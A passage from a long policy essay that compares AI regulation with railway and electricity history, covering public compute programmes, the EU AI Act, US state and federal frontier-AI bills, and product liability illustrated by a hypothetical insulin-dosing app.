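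A full ban might also reduce supply. Few railways would have given up general freight to keep their mines, but Google might well choose Gemini over its cloud business and, like Meta, use its chips itself. Its cloud customers would then have to find capacity elsewhere. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring Google to spin off the cloud business as a going concern, but they would have to decide which data centres belong to it.

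The line between models and applications is much harder to draw. ChatGPT can search the web, run code and remember earlier conversations, and OpenAI trains its models to use these tools. If a law confined OpenAI to providing models, someone would have to decide whether web search was part of the model or a separate application. The answer could change with each release, and OpenAI could move features across the line, as the Lackawanna railway did with its coal.

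Order 888 offers a more workable rule here, because it didn't require anyone to define where a utility's generating business ended. Under a similar rule, a developer's own applications would have to use the same API as its customers, with the same model versions, at the same price and from the same day. A regulator could partly check this by sending identical requests through the developer's own access and a customer's, then comparing the speed and quality of the answers. It would be harder to stop the developer's app team from hearing about the next model months before anyone else. FERC could separate grid staff from power traders because they did different jobs, but a developer's engineers often improve a model by watching how it fails in the company's own application.

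## Public supply and public finance, from rural electrification to shared computing

Equal access, price caps and separation are rules for privately owned networks. A government can also supply the service itself, or pay someone else to build the infrastructure. The United States did both for railways and electricity, and several governments now do both for computing power.

### Land for railways

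In the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, Congress offered the Union Pacific and Central Pacific companies land and loans to build a line from the Missouri River to California. For each mile of track, a company received alternate square-mile sections of public land on both sides, in a checkerboard pattern. Congress doubled the grant in 1864 to 20 sections, or 12,800 acres, a mile. The government kept the sections in between and usually doubled their price from $1.25 to $2.50 an acre, expecting the railway to make them worth more. If buyers paid the higher price, it would make up for the land given away.

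The companies also received 30-year government bonds to sell, worth $16,000 for each mile of track on flat land and $48,000 for each mile in the mountains. The 1864 law let them borrow the same amount again from private investors and gave those investors first claim on the railway if it failed.

In return, the companies accepted several conditions:

- They had to carry mail, troops and government freight on request, for no more than private customers paid.
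- Congress could lower their rates once net earnings passed 10% of the construction cost.
- From 1864, each company had to give traffic from the other subsidised lines equal rates and service.

Most of these protected the government as a customer or lender. The 10% limit could have helped farmers, but Union Pacific's insiders had overpaid Crédit Mobilier, a construction firm they owned, and the inflated cost raised the profit the railway could make before the limit applied. No agency enforced the equal-service rule, and Union Pacific fought for years with a connecting line, the Kansas Pacific, over what the rule required.

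### The Tennessee Valley Authority

In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams for flood control, navigation and electricity. President Franklin Roosevelt had campaigned on public power as a "yardstick" for private utilities' rates. State commissions had to judge a private utility's costs largely from the company's own accounts, but a public supplier would know what power cost and could sell it at that price, so anyone could see whether a private company charged too much.

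TVA's first household rates were 3 cents a kilowatt-hour for the first 50 each month and 2 cents for the next 150, when the average American household paid about 5.5 cents. A family using 50 kilowatt-hours a month paid $1.50 instead of about $2.75.

Private utilities replied that TVA's rates were an inaccurate yardstick, and they had a point. TVA paid no federal income tax, used cheap government money, and had to divide the cost of each dam among three purposes. Suppose a dam cost $2 million a year and generated 200 million kilowatt-hours. If TVA charged half the cost to electricity, the power cost 0.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, and if it charged 80%, 0.8 cents. Either share was defensible, because the same dam both controlled floods and generated power.

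In 1939 the main private utility in Tennessee sold its electrical business to TVA and local public systems for about $79 million. The sale left most of the region with a public monopoly and no private company nearby to compare it with.

### Loans for farm lines

In 1935 about 13% of American farms had electricity, against 84% of other homes. Farms were far apart, so each one had to pay for a long stretch of line. Suppose a line cost $1,500 a mile and served three farms per mile. A private company that wanted to recover its money over 20 years at 8% would have needed $4.24 a month from each farm for the line alone, before the cost of generating any power.

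The Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which Roosevelt set up that year, lent money for these lines on much easier terms. Over 25 years at 3%, the same line cost each farm $2.39 a month. REA engineers also simplified the poles and wiring, and got the cost below $1,000 a mile. At $900 a mile, the monthly cost per farm fell to $1.44.

Officials had expected to lend mainly to private utilities, but an industry committee told them that few farms that needed power for major work were without it. Most of the money went to cooperatives that farmers formed themselves, and very few defaulted. The share of farms with electricity reached 33% in 1940, 48% in 1945 and 78% in 1950. Private companies also connected many farms, so the REA doesn't deserve all the credit. Some companies did so because of the REA, building along the busiest roads before a cooperative could get there. Farmers called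 these "spite lines", which often left the cooperative with only the customers who were most expensive to serve.

### Open access in return for public money

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help to finance AI infrastructure, then softened the remark after criticism. In Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the public took the risk of the transcontinental railway while the companies kept the rewards. The government won good terms for its own freight but left farmers unprotected until 1887. Wheeler wants duties attached to any AI guarantee from the start. Companies that accepted one would have to offer compute without unjust discrimination, make data portable and keep distribution channels open, including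 links to foundation models.

Wheeler is persuasive about timing, because a company has the most reason to accept a duty before it gets the money. But he lists computing capacity with data and algorithms as things people can share without using them up, which isn't true of a chip that is already fully used. A data centre with an open-access duty still has to turn some customers away when it is full, so the duty needs a rule about who goes first.

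The usual objection to attaching conditions to subsidies is that they deter investment. A company that must serve its rivals expects to earn less, so it will ask for a larger subsidy or build without one. The American broadband programme of 2009 is a fair test. Congress provided $7.2 billion, and recipients had to treat internet traffic equally and let other networks connect. The conditions put off AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, but the first round still drew about 2,200 applications for $28 billion, roughly seven times the money on offer in that round.

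This is less reassuring for AI, since far fewer organisations can build a data centre with 100,000 chips than can lay cable in a rural county. Governments also have less leverage over companies that are building anyway. Wheeler cites a McKinsey forecast of $5.2 trillion in worldwide spending on AI data centres by 2030, about 40% of it in the United States, and a company spending on that scale can easily refuse a modest grant. A loan guarantee would be harder to refuse, since cutting the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by one percentage point would save the company $1 billion a year.

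India is trying a different kind of condition, an equity stake. The government is set to take 1 to 2% of Sarvam, a start-up that trains models on subsidised chips, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the reported valuation of $1.5 billion. Taxpayers would share in any success, but the stake would give Sarvam's customers and competitors no rights.

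### Five governments' programmes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource since January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers free use of computers that federal agencies and more than 25 private partners provide, and has supported over 800 projects. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators. In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which will run the portal and help users but won't buy many chips.

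The pilot's computing power is small. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated the initial capacity at about 5,000 H100s, and much of it was already in use for other research. NSF later announced a gift of one million H100 hours from the cloud company Voltage Park. That is enough to run 114 chips for a year and would cost about $2.7 million at October's prices. In August 2026 NSF added a $100 million programme for state and regional computing hubs.

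California's planned public cloud, CalCompute, has no chips. The California Legislature's 2025 law on frontier AI, *CA SB53*, asked for a plan, but only if lawmakers set aside money for it, and they left it out of this year's budget. An independent group then formed the planning consortium with the state's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). Its report is due by 1 January. In November a state agency recommended funding CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verifiers, and using it partly to let outside researchers test advanced models. Meanwhile, Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some California colleges are building their own data centres and alternatives to ChatGPT, while still buying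 from commercial providers.

The European Union has 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups, small companies and researchers time on public supercomputers, mostly for free. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Together they would more than double the EU's AI compute, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026). The plan is for about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors, but governments had firmly committed only about €1 billion. The chips will still come from American companies.

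India has mostly paid for access to privately owned chips. Private providers had made 38,231 available by March 2026, at an average of about ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour after subsidy, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Of the 190 approved projects, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and small businesses. Some prices were much higher than the average. In March, IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* listed an eight-chip A100 server at about ₹3,175 an hour on demand, or nearly ₹400 a chip.

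By August India had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Running 38,231 chips for a year would provide about 335 million chip-hours, so this is under 3% of one year's capacity, although the approved total may leave out chips reserved for companies training large models. The winning providers will probably offer capacity to foreign customers, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Indian developers were still struggling to get chips, memory and power, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), so the presence of chips on the government's list evidently does not mean that start-ups can use them.

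The physicist Nishant Sahdev argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) that global competition will make compute cheaper even without Indian subsidies. He cites an estimate that compute takes more than 40% of the mission's budget, and would spend more on data in India's many languages. He is probably right that foreign companies won't collect enough of this data. His case against subsidising compute is weaker while even the ageing H100 chip stays expensive to rent.

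China's programme is the largest and the hardest to compare with others. Since 2022 the government has directed data centres to eight national hubs, many in western regions with cheap energy, and it plans to link them so that customers can buy computing across the network. By mid-2024 it had put about 43.5 billion yuan ($6 billion) directly into the hubs. They had room for 1.95 million server racks, with about 63% in use. Cities also give companies vouchers that cover part of their computing bills, and Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these in 2025.

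| Programme | What it supplies | Main users | Price | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research resource | Time on federal and donated computers | Researchers, teachers | Free | About 5,000 H100s' worth at the start |
| CalCompute | Nothing yet | Universities, nonprofits and public bodies (planned) | Undecided | No state budget |
| EU AI factories | Time on public supercomputers | Start-ups, small companies, researchers | Mostly free | 19 sites |
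| EU gigafactories | Large shared clusters (planned) | Model developers | Undecided | Up to 7 sites, 100,000 chips or more each |
| India | Subsidised rental of private chips | Government bodies, start-ups, universities | About 70 cents an hour on average | 38,231 chips |
| China | Hubs, a linking network and vouchers | Companies, public bodies | Market price less vouchers | 1.95 million racks in 2024 |

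Private spending is far larger than most of these budgets. Nvidia's data centre sales are about $1.2 billion a day. The EU's €10 billion ($11.4 billion; BNN Bloomberg, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026) equals less than ten days of those sales, and India's five-year budget of a little over $1 billion equals about one day.

### Public compute and public models

All these programmes mainly supply compute, which helps people who can train or run their own model, whereas a public model would help anyone who wants to use one. *Public AI – White Paper* (Sieker, Tarkowski, Gimpel and colleagues, 2025) places projects on a six-level scale of how public they are. The EU's AI factories are at level three, because the public controls the computers but not what users make with them. OLMo, a fully open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is at level five rather than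 six because it relies on commercial computing. Spain's Alia is at level six, with public data, a public model and public computers.

The Public AI Network would also judge a project by whether people can use it free or at cost, whether the public has ultimate control, and whether its funding lasts. Brandon Jackson, a member of the network, argues in a talk for Aspen Digital that public AI should charge for its services, as water utilities do. A supplier that depends on customers' payments has to find out what people want, and a grant-funded one may run out of money even if many people use it. TVA and the farm cooperatives charged their customers too. But a price that covers costs would exclude some of the students and researchers whom the American pilot serves for free.

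India's approach is hard to place on the scale. The government has backed 20 proposals for foundation models, but a private company that builds one with subsidised chips may still own it and set the terms.

### Whether a public supplier can restrain private ones

The Public AI Network expects a reliable public option to "guarantee the big players play fairly". The history of electricity gives this some support. The economist William Emmons concluded that competition from public power had reduced private utilities' rates in the 1930s and early 1940s. Rates also fell in places far from any public dam, as generating costs dropped and households bought more appliances, so the yardstick can't explain the whole decline. Carl Kitchens found in 2014 that TVA power gave counties little or no extra economic growth. That could mean public power had no particular advantage, or that neighbouring companies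 had matched its prices, as the yardstick was meant to make them do.

TVA was a serious threat to private power companies because it could take their customers. From 1935, a town that disliked its private supplier could vote to build its own wires, get a federal grant for up to 45% of the cost and buy power from TVA. Companies had to consider that possibility even in towns that never held a vote.

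A small public programme with limited places doesn't put the same pressure on private prices. Suppose customers want 100 units of compute, private clouds charge $3 a unit, and a public cloud sells 5 units at $1 to applicants it approves. The buyers of those 5 units save $2 on each, but the other 95 units still sell at $3 because their buyers have nowhere else to go. If the public cloud instead promised to serve anyone at $2, nobody would pay a private cloud more than $2 for the same service. The promise affects private prices more than the public cloud's market share does, but only a supplier with enough capacity can keep it.

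None of the American or Indian programmes makes that promise. India's chips are cheap for approved users, but the providers can sell their remaining capacity to anyone in the world. The gigafactories could have more effect, since 700,000 chips would be a large part of Europe's supply. But private investors are supposed to provide two-thirds of the money and will expect market returns, whereas TVA had no shareholders.

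A small public cloud could still serve as a yardstick in Roosevelt's original sense. If it published its full cost per chip-hour, regulators would have a figure to compare with private companies' undisclosed costs. They would have to adjust it for taxes and cheap public borrowing, and keep adjusting it as chips change.

Governments could use a public model to hold down prices without owning many chips, because any number of companies can host copies of it. Some of these programmes could train one. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100s could pass the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month. India's 38,231 chips would need about 11 weeks if they were all H100s, but they are spread among many providers and couldn't easily work as one machine. American developers had already reached 10^26 operations by 2025, so a model trained this way would probably compete with their cheaper models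 rather than their newest ones.

Private companies such as DeepSeek already release models like that, so a public one would add little price pressure at first. Its value would be as insurance, because a private developer can stop publishing its models at any time. For that reason, Sieker and colleagues want governments to keep at least one fully open model near the frontier.

For now, a large public buyer may get more from private suppliers than a small public competitor can. In June, California negotiated a 50% discount on Anthropic's Claude for its agencies, a month after CalCompute dropped out of the state budget.

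## Product safety rules and liability, from electrical goods to AI systems

Loans and price rules brought electricity into American homes but did not prevent electrical fires. Insurers, engineers and courts took on that problem, treating wires, lamps and eventually electricity itself as products.

### Insurers and the testing laboratory

In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurance companies, published rules for installing electric lights. Its members paid for fire damage, so they charged less to insure buildings that followed the rules. In 1897 engineers, insurers and manufacturers replaced several competing sets of rules with the National Electrical Code, which many American cities and states later wrote into law.

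In 1894, the engineer William Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago, with money from insurers, to test insulation and wiring. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, and from 1898 it published a list of devices it had approved. No law required manufacturers to send lamp sockets to UL, but builders preferred approved sockets because they cut a building's insurance bill.

Companies also tried to use the fear of accidents against their rivals. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a Manhattan street, in front of a crowd. Thomas Edison, whose companies sold direct current, wanted to ban his competitors' alternating currents, which he called "as unnecessary as they are dangerous". High voltage can kill with either type of current. Burying the wires would have protected people better than a ban, but Edison argued against burying them too.

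### Whether electricity is a product

On 28 September 1974 a transformer on a pole exploded outside a house that Ralph and Dorothy Ransome rented out near Waukesha, Wisconsin. Lightning had probably damaged the equipment a few days earlier. Between 1,000 and 4,000 volts went through the meter into a house that ran on 120 to 240. The fuses could handle 600 volts at most, and the house caught fire.

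The Ransomes sued the power company under strict liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay for the harm even if it took every possible care. In Wisconsin they had to prove that:

- the product was defective when it left the seller's control.
- the defect made it unreasonably dangerous to the user.
- the defect was a substantial cause of the damage.
- the seller was in the business of selling such products.
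- the product reached the user without substantial change.

In *Ransome v. Wisconsin Electric Power Co* (1979), the Wisconsin Supreme Court overruled a jury that had decided the electricity wasn't defective, and found for the Ransomes. The company had argued that electricity isn't a product. The judges conceded that distributing it "might well be a service", but thought that an ordinary user sees the electricity itself as something to consume. The company had about 100,000 transformers of this type and knew of no earlier fire, but that didn't help its case. Blaming the lightning didn't help either, because lightning often strikes power lines and the company had fitted equipment to deal with it.

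The judges also gave practical reasons. A household can't protect itself from 4,000 volts and can't realistically do without electricity, which it can usually buy from only one company. That company is better placed to prevent the accident and insure against it. So the utility's monopoly, which was the reason for regulating its prices, was also a reason to hold it liable as the seller of a product.

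The Wisconsin Supreme Court put the boundary at the meter, where the sale takes place. Ten years earlier it had refused to apply strict liability when a child was hurt flying a model aeroplane into a power line, because the company hadn't yet sold that electricity. Courts in other states disagreed about whether electricity was a product. In *Houston Lighting & Power Co. v. Reynolds* (1988), the Texas Supreme Court called it a commodity and a product, but questioned whether power still at 35,000 volts on a transmission line had entered commerce. The same year, Ohio's highest court called electricity a service and found it "curious" that passing through a meter should turn a service into a product.

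The label matters because of what the injured person has to prove. If electricity is a service, the householder must show that the utility was careless, as the law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani explains in *Is Electricity a “Product”?*

### How product regulation works

Product regulation is meant to prevent injuries, while liability applies after they happen. Under the European system, the maker of a kettle decides its intended purpose, which is boiling water at home. The law sets essential requirements in general terms, for instance that the kettle must not give people electric shocks. Standards bodies write the technical detail, such as how hot the handle may get. A maker who follows an officially published standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume the kettle meets the legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

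Before selling the kettle, the maker carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the requirements. For riskier goods, an independent body must take part. The maker then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Market surveillance authorities inspect goods on sale and can order a recall.

The EU based its AI Act on its product safety system, but the Act is also meant to protect fundamental rights, which people testing electrical goods such as kettles did not have to consider.

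### A hiring system under the EU AI Act

Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that ranks job applicants, and employers across Europe buy it. The Act calls the company the provider and each employer a deployer. They would go through these steps:

1. The company works out the risk class from the software's intended purpose. Employment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, with education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes.
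2. It designs the software to meet the essential requirements. It has to manage risks, examine its training data for bias, keep logs, write instructions, reach a suitable level of accuracy and make sure that a person can override the rankings.
3. It tests for bias. To find out whether the software marks down people with Arabic surnames, it may need data on ethnicity, which European privacy law strictly limits. A new article lets it use such data only if no other data will do, and it must delete the data afterwards.
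4. It assesses itself. Among the stand-alone systems on the high-risk list, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can need an outside body. The company then signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database.
5. Each employer follows the instructions, puts a trained person in charge of oversight and tells applicants that it is using the software.
6. The company keeps monitoring the software and reports serious incidents, usually within 15 days. A national authority can order it to fix or withdraw the software, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

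The Lyon company doesn't have to do any of this yet. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before the deadline. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish. The current dates are:

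| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for general-purpose model providers, and most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
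| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

Providers of image, sound and text generators that were on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to mark their output as artificial, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The rules for older systems weaken the deadline further. If the Lyon company sells even one copy before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling that version to new customers without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then put off improvements, including ones that would make the software fairer.

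### Models without an intended purpose

Product safety regulation depends on a product's intended purpose, which determines its risk class, tests and instructions. A foundation model has no single purpose, since it can write a poem, rank job applicants or work out a dose of insulin. If its developer had to satisfy the rules for every possible use, every model would be high-risk. If the duties fell only on the companies that build applications, they would have to vouch for a model whose training data and internal testing they can't see.

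The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. ChatGPT came out while legislators were negotiating, and the final Act added two sets of duties for developers of these models. All of them must document the model, give application makers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when the compute used to train it exceeds a threshold, the developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can follow a code of practice, but this doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that following a published standard would.

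The rules can still assign responsibility in odd ways. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants has given it a high-risk purpose, so the employer may legally become the provider and take on the Lyon company's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a business that retrains someone else's model normally becomes responsible as a model provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. Retraining that uses far less compute than that can change a model's behaviour a lot.

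The European Union also moved away from intended purpose when it banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers any system sold to make such images, and also a general image generator if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and its provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. This test probably suits foundation models better than intended purpose does, but regulators have to decide what was foreseeable and which precautions were reasonable, and can't rely on the product's label.

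### Laws that regulate the developer

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that train models above the American compute threshold, whatever the models are for. Both laws require large developers to publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, but neither requires a model to meet a technical standard. California also requires reports on risks from models that the developer uses only internally, which product law usually wouldn't cover.

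New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban and brought the text close to California's. Illinois passed a similar measure, SB 315, in 2026.

In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that is still in committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill divides developers into three tiers, with more duties for bigger developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

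| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | To a new Commerce Department official |
| Outside checks | None required | New state oversight office | Yearly audit and a licensed verifier |
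| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Not passed |

The FRONTIER Act is closer to product law than either state law is. Its verifiers would ask whether a developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much like the test many American courts apply to a product's design. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. The verifiers would play a role like UL's, but the insurers behind UL lost money when an approved device caused a fire, and a verifier paid by the developer has no such stake. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on the verifiers' independence.

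### Federal pre-emption

The bill would also pre-empt state rules on these subjects, meaning that states could not add their own. AI companies have wanted this for years because they would rather follow one set of rules. Obernolte's office says the bill would avoid a "patchwork" of state regulation.

Congress has rejected broader bans on state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one from a budget bill, and negotiators left another out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year ban on certain state laws in a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan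 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

None of these efforts has produced a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no power to override state laws. Colorado had replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, so the federal government's theory remains untested.

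The state laws therefore still apply. Trahan proposed in November that the FRONTIER Act set only a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive, and Democrats will control the House from January. Someone would then have to decide which state laws are stricter. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15-day one, but a state law with a shorter deadline and smaller fines than the federal law would be harder to judge. The bill would also leave generally applicable state law alone, which should include most product liability suits.

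### Liability for software

European law has counted electricity as a product since 1985, so courts there did not have to decide whether it becomes one when it passes through the customer's meter. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive adds software to the definition and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. Manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by updates under their control or by their failure to supply a safety update. Open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied commercially.

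The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to hand over evidence, and it will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. But claimants can't rely on breaches of the AI Act's high-risk rules until December 2027.

American courts are still deciding whether AI software is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on its Character.AI app. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not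 for claims about the ideas in the conversations. At that stage she declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and she let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case went to trial.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A company that only uses a system would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

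### The insulin dose

Suppose a Dutch man with diabetes asks an app how much insulin to take. The app's maker built it on another company's model, which it reaches through an API. The usual sum for correcting high blood sugar is:

dose = (reading − target) ÷ fall in blood sugar per unit of insulin

His reading is 12, his target is 6 and each unit of insulin lowers his blood sugar by 3, so he needs (12 − 6) ÷ 3 = 2 units. The Netherlands measures blood sugar in millimoles per litre, but the app uses milligrams per decilitre, which gives numbers 18 times larger. If the model converts the reading and the target but not the 3, it calculates (216 − 108) ÷ 3 = 36 units. He injects them and has a seizure.

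The dose calculator app is a product under the new directive. An American company could argue that the app only provided information. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat an encyclopedia of mushrooms as a product after two readers ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. A dose calculator is more like a chart than a book.

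A dose calculator that gives wrong doses may be defective, because a person using it is entitled to expect the right dose, just as the Ransomes expected household voltage. The app's maker could easily have used ordinary code to calculate the dose, or blocked any dose above a safe limit. Its lawyers might reply that the model rarely makes this mistake. But if experts sent the model the same request 1,000 times and it got 20 wrong, that 2% error rate would mean 1,000 wrong doses a day with 50,000 daily requests. The Wisconsin judges found a defect in the Ransomes' case even though the company knew of no earlier failure.

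The app's logs should show his question and the app's answer, which would help establish causation. The companies will probably argue that an experienced patient would have noticed that 36 units was far too many, or that the app warned him to consult a doctor. European courts can reduce his compensation if he was partly at fault, but a warning that people routinely ignore is a weak defence when the app exists to give doses.

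**Who pays.** That depends on where the mistake came from:

| What the evidence shows | Who probably pays |
|---|---|
| The app's instructions told the model to convert only the first two figures | App maker |
| The instructions were correct, and the developer had advertised the model for medical sums | Both |
| The developer had warned customers not to use the model for doses | App maker |
| The developer replaced the model overnight, and the new version makes the mistake | Developer, and the app maker if it should have retested |

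Under the directive, the supplier of a component is not liable if the defect lies in the design of the finished product. If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies divide the costs between themselves. The injured person can therefore still claim from the model's developer if the app's maker is a start-up with no money. This also gives the developer a reason to check what its customers are building, and small customers may then face stricter terms.

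### Where the product framing helps and where it doesn't

In the insulin case, an identifiable company has a duty and an injured man can get compensation. Nobody has to work out what a token costs or how long a chip lasts, as a regulator setting prices would. Nathan Leamer, who runs a lobbying group that favours pre-emption, argues that existing laws such as product liability can deal with harms from AI, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. He would let companies move fast and leave the courts to deal with any problems. But the Ransomes waited more than four years for their judgment, and a developer may replace its model many times in that period.

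Leamer's approach works badly when many people each lose a little. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 10 jobs, each with a 0.5% chance, and the Lyon company's software halves the chances of 300 of them because of their surnames. If the job pays €40,000 a year, each of the 300 loses a 0.25% chance of it, worth €100 in the first year. Few people would sue over €100 even if they found out, and the directive doesn't cover lost job prospects. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have helped people prove fault-based claims, including claims of discrimination. Discrimination law still applies, but an applicant rarely sees how the software ranked everyone else. The AI Act's bias checks are more useful here because an inspector can act without waiting for a victim to complain.

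Changes after the sale are also a problem. A kettle stays the way its maker designed it, but a developer can alter a hosted model every week. European law handles this reasonably well when the provider stays in control, because the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification and the directive covers updates. Downloadable models are harder to regulate because nobody can recall the copies and anyone can remove the safeguards with a little retraining. The developer can then argue that someone else changed the product before it reached the user.

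Insurers made electrical safety profitable because fires in different houses were mostly independent, so they could predict their yearly losses and set premiums. A flaw in one foundation model could cause harm through thousands of applications in the same week, which would be much harder for an insurer to price. A catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 describes, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, might bankrupt the company meant to pay for it.

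Product rules also do not address market power. When Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, the model worked as well as before, so Windsurf's customers had no defect to complain about. The rules can even strengthen large companies, because the cost of testing and paperwork is mostly fixed. A €300,000 assessment costs €3 per customer for a provider with 100,000 customers and €300 per customer for one with 1,000.

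## Duties to serve everyone and duties to withhold dangerous capabilities

Product safety rules give an AI developer reasons to check who its customers are and to turn some of them away, while equal-access rules like those for railways discourage it from refusing anyone. If the developer had a duty to serve with no exceptions, it would have to sell help with hacking to anyone who paid. Without such a duty, it can refuse any customer, even a competitor, and say it is being cautious. Railways and utilities faced both pressures long before AI companies did.

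### Chlorine by rail

US Magnesium produces chlorine as a by-product at its plant in Rowley, Utah. Chlorine gas can kill people who breathe it. In 2005 a train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, broke open a tank car of it, and nine people died. Union Pacific declined to quote rates for carrying US Magnesium's chlorine to four destinations in Louisiana and Texas, and the dispute went to the Surface Transportation Board, which now regulates railways. The trips would average 1,900 miles and pass through two "High Threat Urban Areas", according to the Board's March announcement (2009).

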